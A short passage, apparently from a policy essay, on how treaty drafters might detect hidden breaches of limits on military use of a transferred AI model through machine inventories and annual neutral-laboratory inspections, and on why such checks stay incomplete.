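Drafters can make some hidden breaches easier to notice by adding duties that the recipient must perform openly. The recipient could promise to list every machine that runs the model and to let a neutral laboratory test the models on its military networks once a year. As with chips that stop responding, a refusal would itself be a breach, although it would not show that the armed forces had used the model. Many governments would reject this access to their military systems, and one that accepted it could still hide a copy on a machine the laboratory never saw.
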